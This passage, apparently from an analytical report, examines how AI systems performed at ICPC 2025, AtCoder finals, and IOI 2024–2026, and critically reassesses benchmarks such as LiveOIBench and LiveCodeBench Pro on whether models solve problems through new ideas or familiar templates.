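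If the paper's account is complete, the judge's verdicts still show that an AI system solved 22 new tasks, passing the real hidden tests within the time allowed. Supporting the claim that it consistently beats the best human programmers would require more rounds at the level of Round 1088, with organisers who know that an AI system is taking part.

### The ICPC World Finals of 2025

At the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI and Google each ran a system on the same problems under the same time limit, with the organisers' knowledge.

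OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. According to a statement by OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, reproduced in Willison (2025), it received the problems in the same PDF files as the students. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The first submission was correct for each of 11 problems. GPT-5 solved those 11, but only the experimental model solved the last and hardest problem, on the ninth submission. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically for the ICPC. The models could compile and run their programs but had no internet access.

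Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems. It competed remotely, under the organisers' guidance, and started ten minutes after the students. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its total time under ICPC rules was 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) supports both comparisons. St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems and 1,478 minutes. The University of Tokyo came second with 10 problems and 1,116 minutes, so a team with 10 problems and 677 minutes would have finished between them. With 12 problems, OpenAI would have won whatever its total time.

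The scoreboard also helps clarify which problem no human team solved, which news reports left unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* named Problem C, which Gemini solved. The same site's later article, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), said that OpenAI solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission, something no human team had managed. That could refer either to solving that problem or to solving all 12.

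Problem C was the only one that no human team solved. Problem G had the next fewest solutions. The National University of Singapore solved it after 270 minutes and St. Petersburg after 298, two minutes before the end. Rohaninejad did not say which problem took nine submissions. If it was G, two human teams also solved it. Either way, OpenAI's system solved every problem, so it must have solved C.

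No team solved C, but this is weaker evidence of its difficulty than it seems, because only four of the contest's 1,877 submissions were for C, each from a different team. Teams sensibly spend their time on problems they see others solving, and three people sharing one computer can't try everything, so some teams might have solved C with more time. A team's total can also hide success on a very hard problem. The National University of Singapore solved G at its first attempt but finished 25th, with eight problems solved.

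AI systems don't have to choose in this way, which explains part of their advantage but not the accuracy of OpenAI's submissions. OpenAI's system made 20 submissions for 12 solved problems, compared with 21 for 11 by St. Petersburg. Tokyo was more accurate than either, with 11 submissions for its 10 problems. OpenAI's models may have written many more programs than they submitted, but they still had to select the correct ones without the hidden tests, and for 11 problems their first submission was correct.

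Nobody has been able to repeat the comparison with the stronger models of 2026. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next World Finals as 15 to 20 November 2026, but ICPC has since moved the event to April 2027. The article lists Google and OpenAI among the contest's sponsors.

### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

OpenAI also competes in exhibition matches at the AtCoder finals, which it sponsors. It first competed there in 2025, in the heuristic division. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the human finalists. The model led for much of the contest but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known online as Psyho. Dębiak had previously worked at OpenAI, according to heise online's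 *AI loses in coding duel* (2025).

Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) reported scores of 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5 percent. OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division that year. Its models weren't yet good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

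In July 2026 OpenAI entered and won both divisions. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem that they thought would favour humans, but the AI system won easily over the two days. Scores in a heuristic contest don't translate directly into skill, so the size of the win is hard to interpret. In an interview with Understanding AI, Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system.

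The algorithm division is more relevant to the question of new ideas. Dębiak, who followed it on X, said AtCoder's onsite algorithm problems require a lot of thought and relatively little code, which is close to the definition of an observation-heavy problem. The contest lasted seven hours and had 12 human finalists, all among the best in the world.

The system solved problems A, B and C fairly quickly. After two hours it had made several unsuccessful attempts at D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E, the last problem, some time later. In Dębiak's view, AI had moved beyond the stage where it found a solution either quickly or not at all.

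During the contest, Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said he had expected the system to solve every problem, because in tests on earlier AtCoder contests it usually finished within an hour. But he considered problems D and E significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of additional software for using more computation during the contest. It had no internet access. He said OpenAI's systems would have failed on most of these problems six months earlier.

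Minaiev had an interest in describing the problems as hard, but the human results support him. No human solved C or E. OpenAI's system scored the maximum of 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. AtCoder assigned 900 points each to A and B, 1,500 to C, and 2,500 each to D and E, so the best human must have solved A, B and D.

The leading human solved D, which had held up the AI system for three hours, but not C, which the system solved quickly. The setters had also given C a much lower point value than D. Evidently, models and people still find different problems hard, as was the case with o3. In this contest, however, the difference affected only how long the system took, because it eventually solved every problem.

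The slow progress on D and E is some of the best evidence against the view that models only apply familiar templates. If the system had recognised a standard method, it would probably have finished within an hour, as it did on older contests. Instead it failed repeatedly over several hours before solving two new problems, including one that none of the 12 finalists solved. It could still have succeeded by trying a very large number of combinations of known techniques. The judge told contestants during the contest whether each attempt was correct, and wrong attempts carried little penalty. The human finalists had the same feedback but could not test nearly as many ideas.

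### ALE-Agent and the limits of a single win

OpenAI's wins come from a handful of contests. ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, has competed more often, so its record gives a better idea of how much we can infer about a contestant from one win. It enters AtCoder's regular heuristic contests under its own account, with AtCoder's permission. In December 2025 it won AHC058, a four-hour contest, ahead of 804 human participants.

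ALE-Agent had done less well in other contests than in AHC058, which it won, so that result alone overstates its strength. It finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in a contest described in Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The Russian news site CNews, in *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), reported that it had placed between 8th and 53rd in contests before the win. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 from all its results, which corresponds to 66th place among active users.

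The same caution applies to the other live results, but less strongly to OpenAI's 2026 system, which scored nearly twice as much as the best human in the algorithm final. A margin that large is less likely to be luck than a narrow one. But a rating depends on many contests with different kinds of problems, and no leading AI system has a public record like that in live algorithm contests. GrandCode comes closest, with three rounds, two of them in the lower division.

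Equal time limits don't give humans and AI systems equal resources. During AHC058, ALE-Agent called GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times, or about 20 calls a minute for four hours, at a total cost of about $1,300. No person can work through thousands of separate attempts in that time. The reports on OpenAI's entries in Baku and Tokyo don't include a cost, so outsiders can't compare their efficiency. The gap in resources exists even when a system keeps to the human limits on time, internet access and submissions, as the one built by Ficek and colleagues did at IOI 2026. That system scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human.

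Live contests also give little evidence of how a system found its solution. They rule out leaked solutions, but the problems may still resemble older ones, and the judge checks only the final program. AHC058 is an exception, because Sakana AI published ALE-Agent's logs and experts examined them.

The contest asked for a plan for building machines that produce apples, and other machines that produce those machines. The setters expected contestants to find a good overall strategy first and then refine it by simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. ALE-Agent also used simulated annealing, but some of its changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. It also valued machines that were not yet running as if they were already productive, a technique it called "virtual power".

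Sakana AI describes the result as a novel algorithm that outperformed the intended solution. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, agreed that it went beyond what the setters had expected, unlike most of ALE-Agent's earlier solutions. He noted that the human runner-up, yosupo, had also used large changes to the plan. The central idea was therefore new to the setters, but a strong contestant could find it in the same four hours.

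Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to do badly because a good solution seemed to need an insight gained from experiments. ALE-Agent won. The standings could not show how, but Nochide found no sign of that insight in the logs. The system had instead tried a vast number of promising variations and come across a clever form of simulated annealing that Nochide had not anticipated.

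## Results at the International Olympiad in Informatics

The IOI gives partial credit and shows subtask scores after every submission, so an AI system can reach a high total by solving hard problems completely, collecting partial credit on many of them, or using its scores to improve failed attempts. Developers have reported results for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests, some from live runs during the contest and others from later runs on problems that were already public.

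### 2024: gold-medal programs that o1-ioi did not pick out

OpenAI's o1-ioi took part live in IOI 2024. A member of the IOI's technical committee hosted a portal so that o1-ioi could submit programs under the same conditions as the contestants, including the limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how the system chose what to submit.

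The researchers treated each subtask as a separate problem by removing the other subtasks from the statement. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The system could submit only a tiny fraction of these, so it first sorted them by behaviour.

To cluster its candidate programs, o1-ioi wrote generators, which produce random inputs, and validators, which check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75 percent of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs. It ran every candidate on all of them and put candidates with identical outputs in the same cluster. If the problem were Backspace, two correct programs would share a cluster even if one worked from the end of the strings and the other filled in a table. A program that mishandled an empty screen would probably end up in a different cluster.

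Next, the system ranked the clusters. A learned scoring function rated each program, and programs lost points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the sample tests. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for every program the system had already submitted from it. The penalty kept the system from using all its submissions on one cluster. The researchers tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.

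The system rotated its submissions among the subtasks, starting with the hardest. When a program earned full marks on a subtask, the system stopped submitting programs for that subtask. If a harder subtask included all the inputs of the solved one, candidates for it had to agree with the known solution on those inputs, which quickly eliminated many wrong candidates.

The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. According to The Decoder, it narrowly missed a bronze medal. OpenAI's researchers calculated that fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, they found, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360.

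The selection procedure gained 57 points over random choice, while a perfect one would have gained about 206. The 362.14 points came from only ten programs, one or two per problem, and the rules allowed 300 submissions in all. The system would therefore have scored enough for a gold medal if its selection procedure had identified those ten programs.

But better selection would not have raised the score much further. Even with 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi earned full marks on only one problem, Nile. It got 79.64 points on Message, 71.5 on Sphinx, 44 on Hieroglyphs, 37 on Mosaic and 30 on Tree. (OpenAI lists 42 for Mosaic, but that counts one subtask twice, and only 37 fits the total.) No submitted program earned the other 238 points, so better selection could not have gained them.

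The Mosaic programs show how a system can earn partial credit without the main idea. The task is to count the black tiles in parts of a grid whose first row and column determine all the other colours. One program coloured every tile and stored running totals, a textbook technique that works only on small grids. The other relied on the tiles forming a checkerboard away from the edges, which happens only in special cases. Together they earned more than a third of the marks.

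OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. The run took place after the contest, but the training data for that version of o3 ended before it, and a search of the data found no sign of the problems. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the original statement, without dividing it into subtasks, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. Even with this crude rule, o3 beat the score that o1-ioi reached with 10,000 submissions, so its advantage must have come largely from writing better programs.

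### 2025: a live gold and several retrospective ones

OpenAI entered the online track of IOI 2025, again live and under the contestants' limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, it ranked sixth against the 330 human participants, in the 98th percentile, and first among the AI entrants. OpenAI had not trained a model for the event. The Decoder reported that it used several general reasoning models, including the one behind its result at that year's mathematics olympiad, and a much simpler procedure for selecting answers than in 2024.

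OpenAI's system scored 533.29 points, and the best human scored 591.23. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation the system used or how the selection worked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement over 2024 came from the models and how much from the number of attempts.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA set out to reach gold with a method that others could reproduce. They used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Their system, GenCluster, wrote 5,000 programs for each of the contest's 39 subtasks, 195,000 in all. It clustered the programs by their outputs on generated inputs, much as o1-ioi did, but ranked the clusters differently.

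GenCluster ranks clusters of programs through a tournament. Each cluster's representative, the program with the longest chain of thought, plays ten matches against those of randomly chosen clusters. In each match, gpt-oss-120b compares the two programs and picks one as better. The programs appear in random order because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position. The clusters with the most wins rank highest, and GenCluster submits programs from the top clusters in rotation, as o1-ioi did.

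In a retrospective run on the IOI 2025 problems, GenCluster scored 446.75, about eight points above the gold threshold of 438.3. Samadi and colleagues also applied other selection rules to the same collection of programs:

| How the 50 submissions were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
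| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest chain of thought representing each cluster | 446.75 |

This is a cleaner test of selection than the 2024 comparison, because only the selection rule changes. The rule added almost 150 points compared with random choice. Cluster size did not help, probably because on hard problems correct programs are rare and many wrong ones can give the same output. Longer reasoning was associated with worse programs across the whole collection but with better ones within a cluster. For o3, choosing by the amount of computation had been enough for gold, so a rule that works for one model may fail for another.

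The gold result comes from a single run, had a narrow margin, and took a lot of compute. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion. The score rose from 332.27 with 50 candidate programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000.

Two other models with public weights, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, also reached gold on the 2025 problems in retrospective runs. Nemotron-Cascade 2, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 439.28, less than a point above the gold threshold. When Ficek and colleagues tested it with one attempt per problem, it earned 37.2 percent of the points, or about 223, so roughly half of its gold-medal score depended on having many attempts.

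Developers can adjust a system between retrospective runs and publish the best version, so a margin of one or eight points is weak evidence. NVIDIA later openly used the 2025 problems to adjust a system and prepare it for a single live run the following year.

### How GenCorrect uses its scores

The o1-ioi and GenCluster systems wrote all their programs before submitting any, and used the judge's verdicts only to decide what to submit next. GenCorrect, which Ficek and colleagues developed for IOI 2026, writes new programs in response to its scores. It works in five rounds of ten submissions per problem, which adds up to the limit of 50.

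In the first round, the model sees only the problem statement and writes up to 200 programs. Its instructions are to choose one subtask and find an approach good enough for it. The system discards programs that don't compile, then compares the text of the rest to select ten that differ as much as possible, which makes programs with different approaches more likely to be included. It starts with one that looks complete and repeatedly adds the program least similar to any already chosen. It then groups each remaining program with the most similar of the ten and submits one program from each group.

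The judge returns a score for every subtask. GenCorrect keeps a record A of the best score so far on each subtask t, and updates it after round r:

A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), best score on t in round r), with A_0(t) = 0

Suppose Backspace were an IOI task with subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. If one program scored 20, 0 and 0 on them and another scored 20, 30 and 0, the record after the first round would be 20, 30 and 0.

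In the next round, the model receives this record along with several earlier programs and their scores. The system picks these programs to preserve what already works, address the largest gap in the record, and cover the other gaps. The model must choose a subtask that doesn't yet have full marks, preferably the one with the most points missing. It may borrow from the earlier programs or start again. In the Backspace example, only the last subtask would be left, so all 200 new programs would aim at full-length strings.

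On the IOI 2025 problems, NVIDIA's larger model, Ultra-CC, averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth, passing the gold threshold in the third. A much smaller model, Nano-CC, rose from 360.6 to 468.2. Ultra-CC gained more, so it may have made better use of the feedback.

### The live run of 2026

In August, 375 students from 92 countries competed at IOI 2026 in Tashkent, according to Qazinform's *Kazakh school student among world's top five young programmers*. Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score, 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics with 3 golds* (2026). NVIDIA ran its system during the contest under the contestants' limits. The system submitted to the same platform as the contestants, at most once a minute, and could run code locally.

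For this run, Ficek and colleagues trained a new version of Ultra-CC on solutions from a different model. They also stored its weights at lower numerical precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 percent. They accepted the lower score because a faster model could write more programs in the time available.

For the last round, the team also had the model write 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, because the gains in earlier tests had begun to shrink by that round. To choose among them, the model wrote 50 generators and validators, which the system used to collect 100 valid inputs. The system ran every program on these inputs and ranked the results with a scoring script, also written by the model, that followed the problem's subtasks. The ten highest-ranked programs became the last ten submissions.

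The run used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once. It made 1,800 attempts at each of the six problems. If each attempt took about 84,000 tokens, as in the tests on the 2025 problems, the total was roughly 900 million tokens. GenCluster used 16 times as many tokens on the 2025 problems and scored lower, but its model was different and probably weaker, so the feedback is only one possible reason for the difference.

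The system scored 535.4 points, 37 more than Xu and 174 more than the gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

After the contest they ran the standard version, with 200 programs in every round, five more times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72, so the live result was not a lucky exception. But at least one run scored less than Xu, so beating the best human was likely rather than certain. The larger final round in the live contest may have helped, but the live score is only 14 points above the average and well within the range, so one run can't show whether it did.

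OpenAI's system had scored almost the same in 2025, with 533.29 points, but five people did better that year. The 2026 problems were much harder for people, and the gold threshold fell by 77 points. They were apparently no harder for NVIDIA's system, whose standard version had averaged 502.0 on the 2025 problems. Better training may explain some of this, but the result also fits the evidence from o3 and AtCoder that people and models find different problems hard.

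The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so NVIDIA's account is the only public record of what happened between submissions. The run is still more transparent than GrandCode's undisclosed entries on Codeforces, because Ficek and colleagues describe their method in detail and plan to release the model and the code for running it. Others could then repeat the experiment, although few have access to hundreds of such processors.

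No other developer appears to have published a live result from IOI 2026. In July, The Decoder named the contest as OpenAI's likely next target after its win at AtCoder, but OpenAI has not announced an entry.

### Partial credit and full solutions

A complete solution is better evidence of a new idea than the same number of points spread over easier subtasks, which often need only a slow or standard method, as in Mosaic. Scores on individual problems are public for three of the AI results. Samadi and colleagues also list the problem scores of the 2025 winner and of a silver medallist who just missed gold.

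| Contestant | Total | Problems with full marks | Share of total from those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 2024, retrospective, with 10,000 submissions per problem | 362.14 | 1 | 28% |
| GenCluster, 2025, retrospective | 446.75 | 1 | 22% |
| OpenAI, 2025, live | 533.29 | 3 | 56% |
| Silver medallist, 2025 | 436.72 | 2 | 46% |
| Winner, 2025 | 591.23 | 5 | 85% |

GenCluster completely solved only one problem but finished ahead of the silver medallist, who solved two. The student scored much lower on two other problems, with 44.83 and 37 points to GenCluster's 87.66 and 83. A person has to decide how to divide ten hours among the problems, while GenCluster wrote thousands of programs for every subtask. Its gold is therefore better evidence of its ability to collect points widely than of its ability to finish a hard problem. OpenAI's live result is stronger evidence of the second ability,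 since more than half its points came from complete solutions.

Only the total score from NVIDIA's 2026 run is public. That total, 535.4, could come from five complete solutions and a weak sixth, or from about 89 points on each of six problems.

Guided retries also contributed a large share of NVIDIA's scores. On the 2025 problems, 158 of Ultra-CC's 502 points, nearly a third, came after the first round. Some of that gain would have come without feedback, because the later rounds also add 40 submissions and the recorded score can only rise. In a separate test, Ficek and colleagues had the model write 200 programs per problem without feedback and counted the best score on each subtask, as if all 200 could be submitted. This gave a score of 505. Feedback and selection thus let GenCorrect achieve a similar score with 50 submissions instead of about 200, although it wrote 1,000 programs to do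 so.

The same procedure helped less on ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passed. Over five rounds, the average number of problems solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 out of 12, a fifth of those left unsolved after the first round. On the IOI problems, the later rounds recovered about 60 percent of the missing points. Subtask scores give more information than a rejection, but the IOI also awards points for partial solutions, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

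### Comparisons across many olympiads

The International Olympiad in Informatics sets only six problems a year, which is a small sample. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025 by 14 national and international informatics olympiads. Most olympiads publish their complete tests afterwards, so anyone can grade programs exactly as the organisers did. The benchmark has about 60 tests per problem and uses the official rankings to place models among the human contestants.

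Each of the 34 models wrote eight programs per problem, and the best one counted. On average, GPT-5 did better than 81.76 percent of contestants, and it reached gold level in half of the contests. OpenAI's live system reached the 98th percentile at IOI 2025, but it had more submissions and a way of choosing among candidate programs. Zou and colleagues found that models were weaker at dynamic programming problems that need a creative observation.

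Partial credit mattered little for the stronger models in this test. GPT-5 earned 67.2 percent of the points and completely solved 63.0 percent of the problems. If all problems carried equal weight, complete solutions would account for about 94 percent of its score, compared with about 74 percent for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The test also allows less partial credit than the IOI, because it counts only the best program, while the IOI combines the best subtask results from several.

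These tests are retrospective, and some of the contests took place well before the newest models finished training. Zou and colleagues looked for signs of contamination and found little relation between a model's results and the age or familiarity of a problem. Their published figures don't cover the models of 2026.

Humanity's Last Code Exam, another 2025 benchmark, also takes problems from the top contests. According to Zou and colleagues, it relies mainly on Codeforces for grading and does not score subtasks. A model that solves every subtask but the last would therefore get no credit for the problem.

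Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) has the newest figures, from November. The company tests models on all 18 problems from the IOIs of 2024 to 2026 and grades their programs with the official tests. A model can write, compile and run code in an isolated environment without internet access. It submits one final program per problem and receives no score while working. It therefore lacks the 50 submissions and the subtask feedback that NVIDIA's system depended on, though a single program can still earn partial credit.

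Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 100 percent, fully solving all 18 problems at an average cost per test of $5.31 and $6.50, respectively. On the 2026 problems, each earned 600 points with one submission per problem, compared with 535.4 for NVIDIA's live system. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.89 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.06 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 51.83 percent.

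Vals AI says that the 2026 problems came out after the tested models had been trained, but it gives no training dates for individual models. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because The Decoder reported that OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 in July 2026, a month before the contest. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 91.17 percent over the three years, so even if it had perfect scores for 2024 and 2025, it must have earned at least 73.5 percent on the 2026 problems, or 441 points. That is 80 points above the gold threshold, with a single program per problem and no feedback.

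The leading models no longer need partial credit or guided retries to do well at the IOI. It is unclear how unfamiliar the problems were to them. The IOI sets its problems for secondary-school pupils, the best of whom completely solved five of the six in 2025. Two models scored 100 percent on these 18 problems, so the results can't show how either would do on harder ones.

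## LiveCodeBench Pro: scores on new problems by difficulty and type

The IOI problems no longer separate the best models, and a total score doesn't show which kinds of problem are hard for a model. LiveCodeBench Pro, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2025, includes problems that hardly any human can solve, and medallists from international contests labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it needs. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models succeeded mainly by using familiar templates and writing accurate code. Their data support this less firmly than they suggest, and models have improved a great deal since.

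### How the benchmark sorts its problems

The 584 problems come from Codeforces, from the ICPC and IOI and their qualifying contests, and from a few university competitions. Zheng and colleagues saved each problem while its contest was running, before correct solutions or discussions appeared online. They left out LeetCode, a practice site, because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. For the main results, each model had one attempt at each problem, writing a C++ program without tools.

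The training data for o4-mini ended in May 2024, so it did not include problems from later contests. A model built in 2026 may have been trained on published solutions to those problems.

The benchmark has three difficulty tiers. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, and a world-class contestant usually solves one in about 15 minutes with textbook methods. Medium problems, rated above 2000 and up to 3000, require combining known algorithms with some nontrivial mathematical reasoning. Hard problems, rated above 3000, usually depend on a long derivation or an insight that is far from obvious.

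Codeforces labels problems by type, but anyone with an accepted solution, even a copied one, can edit the labels, and some people mislabel problems on purpose. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a top competitive programmer relabel every problem and at least one other expert check the result. They also sorted the types into knowledge-heavy, logic-heavy and observation-heavy groups.

An AtCoder problem called "Substring 2" illustrates the knowledge-heavy group. Given two strings of zeros and ones, S and T, with up to a million digits each, a program must find the smallest number of digits to change in T so that it appears inside S. The obvious program places T at every possible position and counts the mismatches, which can take 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds.

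A mismatch is a place where S has a 1 and T has a 0, or the reverse. For T placed at position i, the number of mismatches is therefore

sum over j of [S(i+j) × (1 − T(j)) + (1 − S(i+j)) × T(j)]

Once the program has reversed T, each half of this sum is a convolution, the same operation used to multiply polynomials. The fast Fourier transform computes a convolution for all positions together in a few tens of millions of basic steps. Contestants are unlikely to invent the transform during a contest, but those who already know it and have the code ready have almost finished.

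Logic-heavy problems need a careful derivation in which no single step is surprising. In "Group Projects", the task is to count the ways to divide up to 200 students into groups so that the gaps between the fastest and slowest member of each group total at most 1,000. A direct dynamic program needs about four billion steps because its running total can become very negative before it rises again. If the program instead adds the gaps between neighbouring students one by one, the total never falls, so the program can discard every total above 1,000 and needs only about 40 million steps.

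Zheng and colleagues use "Colouring Game", from Codeforces, as their example of an observation-heavy problem. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same with at least one blue cell. Whoever can't move loses. If one colour has more cells, that colour's player wins. If the numbers are equal, only stretches of alternating red and blue matter, and each move removes two neighbouring cells from one of them, leaving two shorter stretches.

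A standard theorem gives each stretch a value, which is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that no single move can produce. The values of separate stretches combine through exclusive-or, an operation on binary digits. Stretches of zero or one cell have value 0 because no move is possible. Stretches of two or three have value 1, and a stretch of four has value 2. Every move from a stretch of five produces a combined value of 1, so its value is 0 and the player who must move loses. When the colours are equal, Alice, who moves first, wins unless the combined value of all stretches is 0.

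The row can have 500,000 cells, and working out every value this way would take far longer than the one second allowed. But a contestant who prints the first few hundred values can notice that, after an irregular start, they repeat every 34 cells. The program then needs only a short table, and the solution fits in twenty lines.

Whether this counts as an insight depends on what the solver has read. Mathematicians know the game on one stretch as Dawson's Kayles, and its period of 34 has been in print since the 1950s, so someone who recognises the game can recall the pattern instead of discovering it. The boundary between observation-heavy and logic-heavy problems is blurred in other ways too. Zheng and colleagues list binary search as observation-heavy in their table of types but discuss it among the logic-heavy ones. They count dynamic programming as logic-heavy, but Zou and colleagues found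 that some dynamic programming problems also need a creative observation.

### The results of 2025

The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1 percent of the easy problems and 53.5 percent of the medium ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 70.4 and 25.4 percent. The non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved 9.9 percent of the easy problems and none of the medium ones. None of the 20 models and settings solved any of the hard problems.

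Zheng and colleagues also rated six models separately on each type of problem. The table below gives the types that matter most for their argument, in order of average difficulty.

| Type | Group | Problems | Average rating of problems | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment trees | Knowledge | 38 | 2629 | o4-mini-high above 2400 |
| Dynamic programming | Logic | 134 | 2431 | o4-mini-high above 2400 |
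| Combinatorics | Logic | 62 | 2423 | o4-mini-high above 2400 |
| Interactive | Observation | 21 | 2152 | o4-mini-high about 1500 |
| Game theory | Observation | 27 | 1900 | Most models below 1500 |
| Constructive | Observation | 120 | 1849 | Most models below 1500 |
| Case work | Observation | 89 | 1713 | All but o4-mini-high below 1500 |
| Greedy | Observation | 163 | 1708 | Most models below 1500 |
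| Ad-hoc | Observation | 103 | 1578 | Most models below 1500 |

A segment tree is a data structure for answering questions about parts of a long list, and contestants usually keep a ready-made version. A greedy solution makes the choice that looks best at each step, and the hard part is finding a rule for which this works. In constructive problems, contestants must build an object with certain properties. Case work means handling special cases carefully, and ad-hoc problems fit no standard method.

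The results also varied with the kind of Codeforces round. Educational rounds, which the table below includes, are built around textbook algorithms.

| Rounds | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 4 | 2052 | 1695 | 1422 |
| Division 3 | 2091 | 1834 | 1456 |
| Educational | 2235 | 1838 | 1333 |
| Division 2 | 2174 | 1433 | 1146 |
| Division 1 | 2040 | 1402 | 1174 |
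| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 1840 | 1580 | 1111 |

Zheng and colleagues give one explanation for both patterns. Segment trees and similar structures appear almost word for word in the training data, and a model can reproduce a long template without the slips that people make. Solutions in combinatorics and dynamic programming follow familiar patterns that a model can also learn. For observation-heavy problems, a model has nothing to retrieve. The easier divisions consist mostly of knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems, while Division 2 and the combined rounds more often need an original idea. On this view, the models' high ratings come from precise code and, where developers allow them, tools, rather than from reasoning better than humans do.

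### How far the results support the template explanation

The 20 zeros on the hard tier add little evidence about whether the models are capable of new ideas, because the models' ratings already predict them. By the Elo formula, a model rated 2116, as o4-mini-high was, has at most a 0.6 percent chance of solving any given problem in that tier, and the weaker models had even less chance.

That calculation relies on the rating, which does not describe o4-mini-high very well. If the problems in each tier were spread evenly by difficulty, a contestant rated 2116 would solve about 94 percent of the easy problems and 19 percent of the medium ones. The model solved fewer easy problems and far more medium ones. Its medium score alone suggests a rating of about 2540. Even at that rating, the formula predicts success on only about 2 percent of hard problems, so a score of zero would not be surprising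 unless the tier contained many problems.

The main scores are based on fewer than 584 problems. Every easy and medium score is a multiple of 1/71, which implies 71 problems in each tier. With that many problems, o4-mini-high's score of 53.5 percent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The ratings by problem type are even less certain. Even if Zheng and colleagues used all 27 game theory problems, the rating for that type would be uncertain by roughly 250 points in each direction. Chance could explain gaps of two or three hundred points between types, but not gaps of a thousand.

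Problem types also differ in difficulty, so a model can have a lower solve rate on a type it is better at. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high solved 75 percent of problems solvable with two pointers, a simple way of scanning a list from two positions, and 37 percent of those solvable with segment trees. But the average two-pointers problem is rated 1777 and the average segment tree problem 2629. After adjusting for this difference, they rate the model higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

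The adjustment is only as good as the Elo formula behind it. In the formula, a contestant's chance of success falls steeply as problems get harder, and o4-mini-high's chance apparently falls more gently. To see the effect, imagine a model whose chance of solving a problem with rating d is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − 2100)/800))

whatever the problem's type. The 800 makes the curve half as steep as the usual one. This model would solve 18 percent of problems at the average difficulty of the segment tree type, and the standard formula would convert that into a rating of about 2365. It would solve 82 percent at the average difficulty of the ad-hoc type and receive a rating of about 1840. The two ratings would differ by 525 points even though the model was equally good at both types.

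The published results partly fit this pattern. o4-mini-high scored above 2400 on the three types with the highest average difficulty, and most models did badly on ad-hoc and greedy problems, which are among the easiest. The formula therefore probably explains some of the gap between types. It can't explain all of it, because interactive problems are harder on average than greedy or game theory problems, and o4-mini-high scored only about 1500 on them, while the imaginary model would score about 2130.

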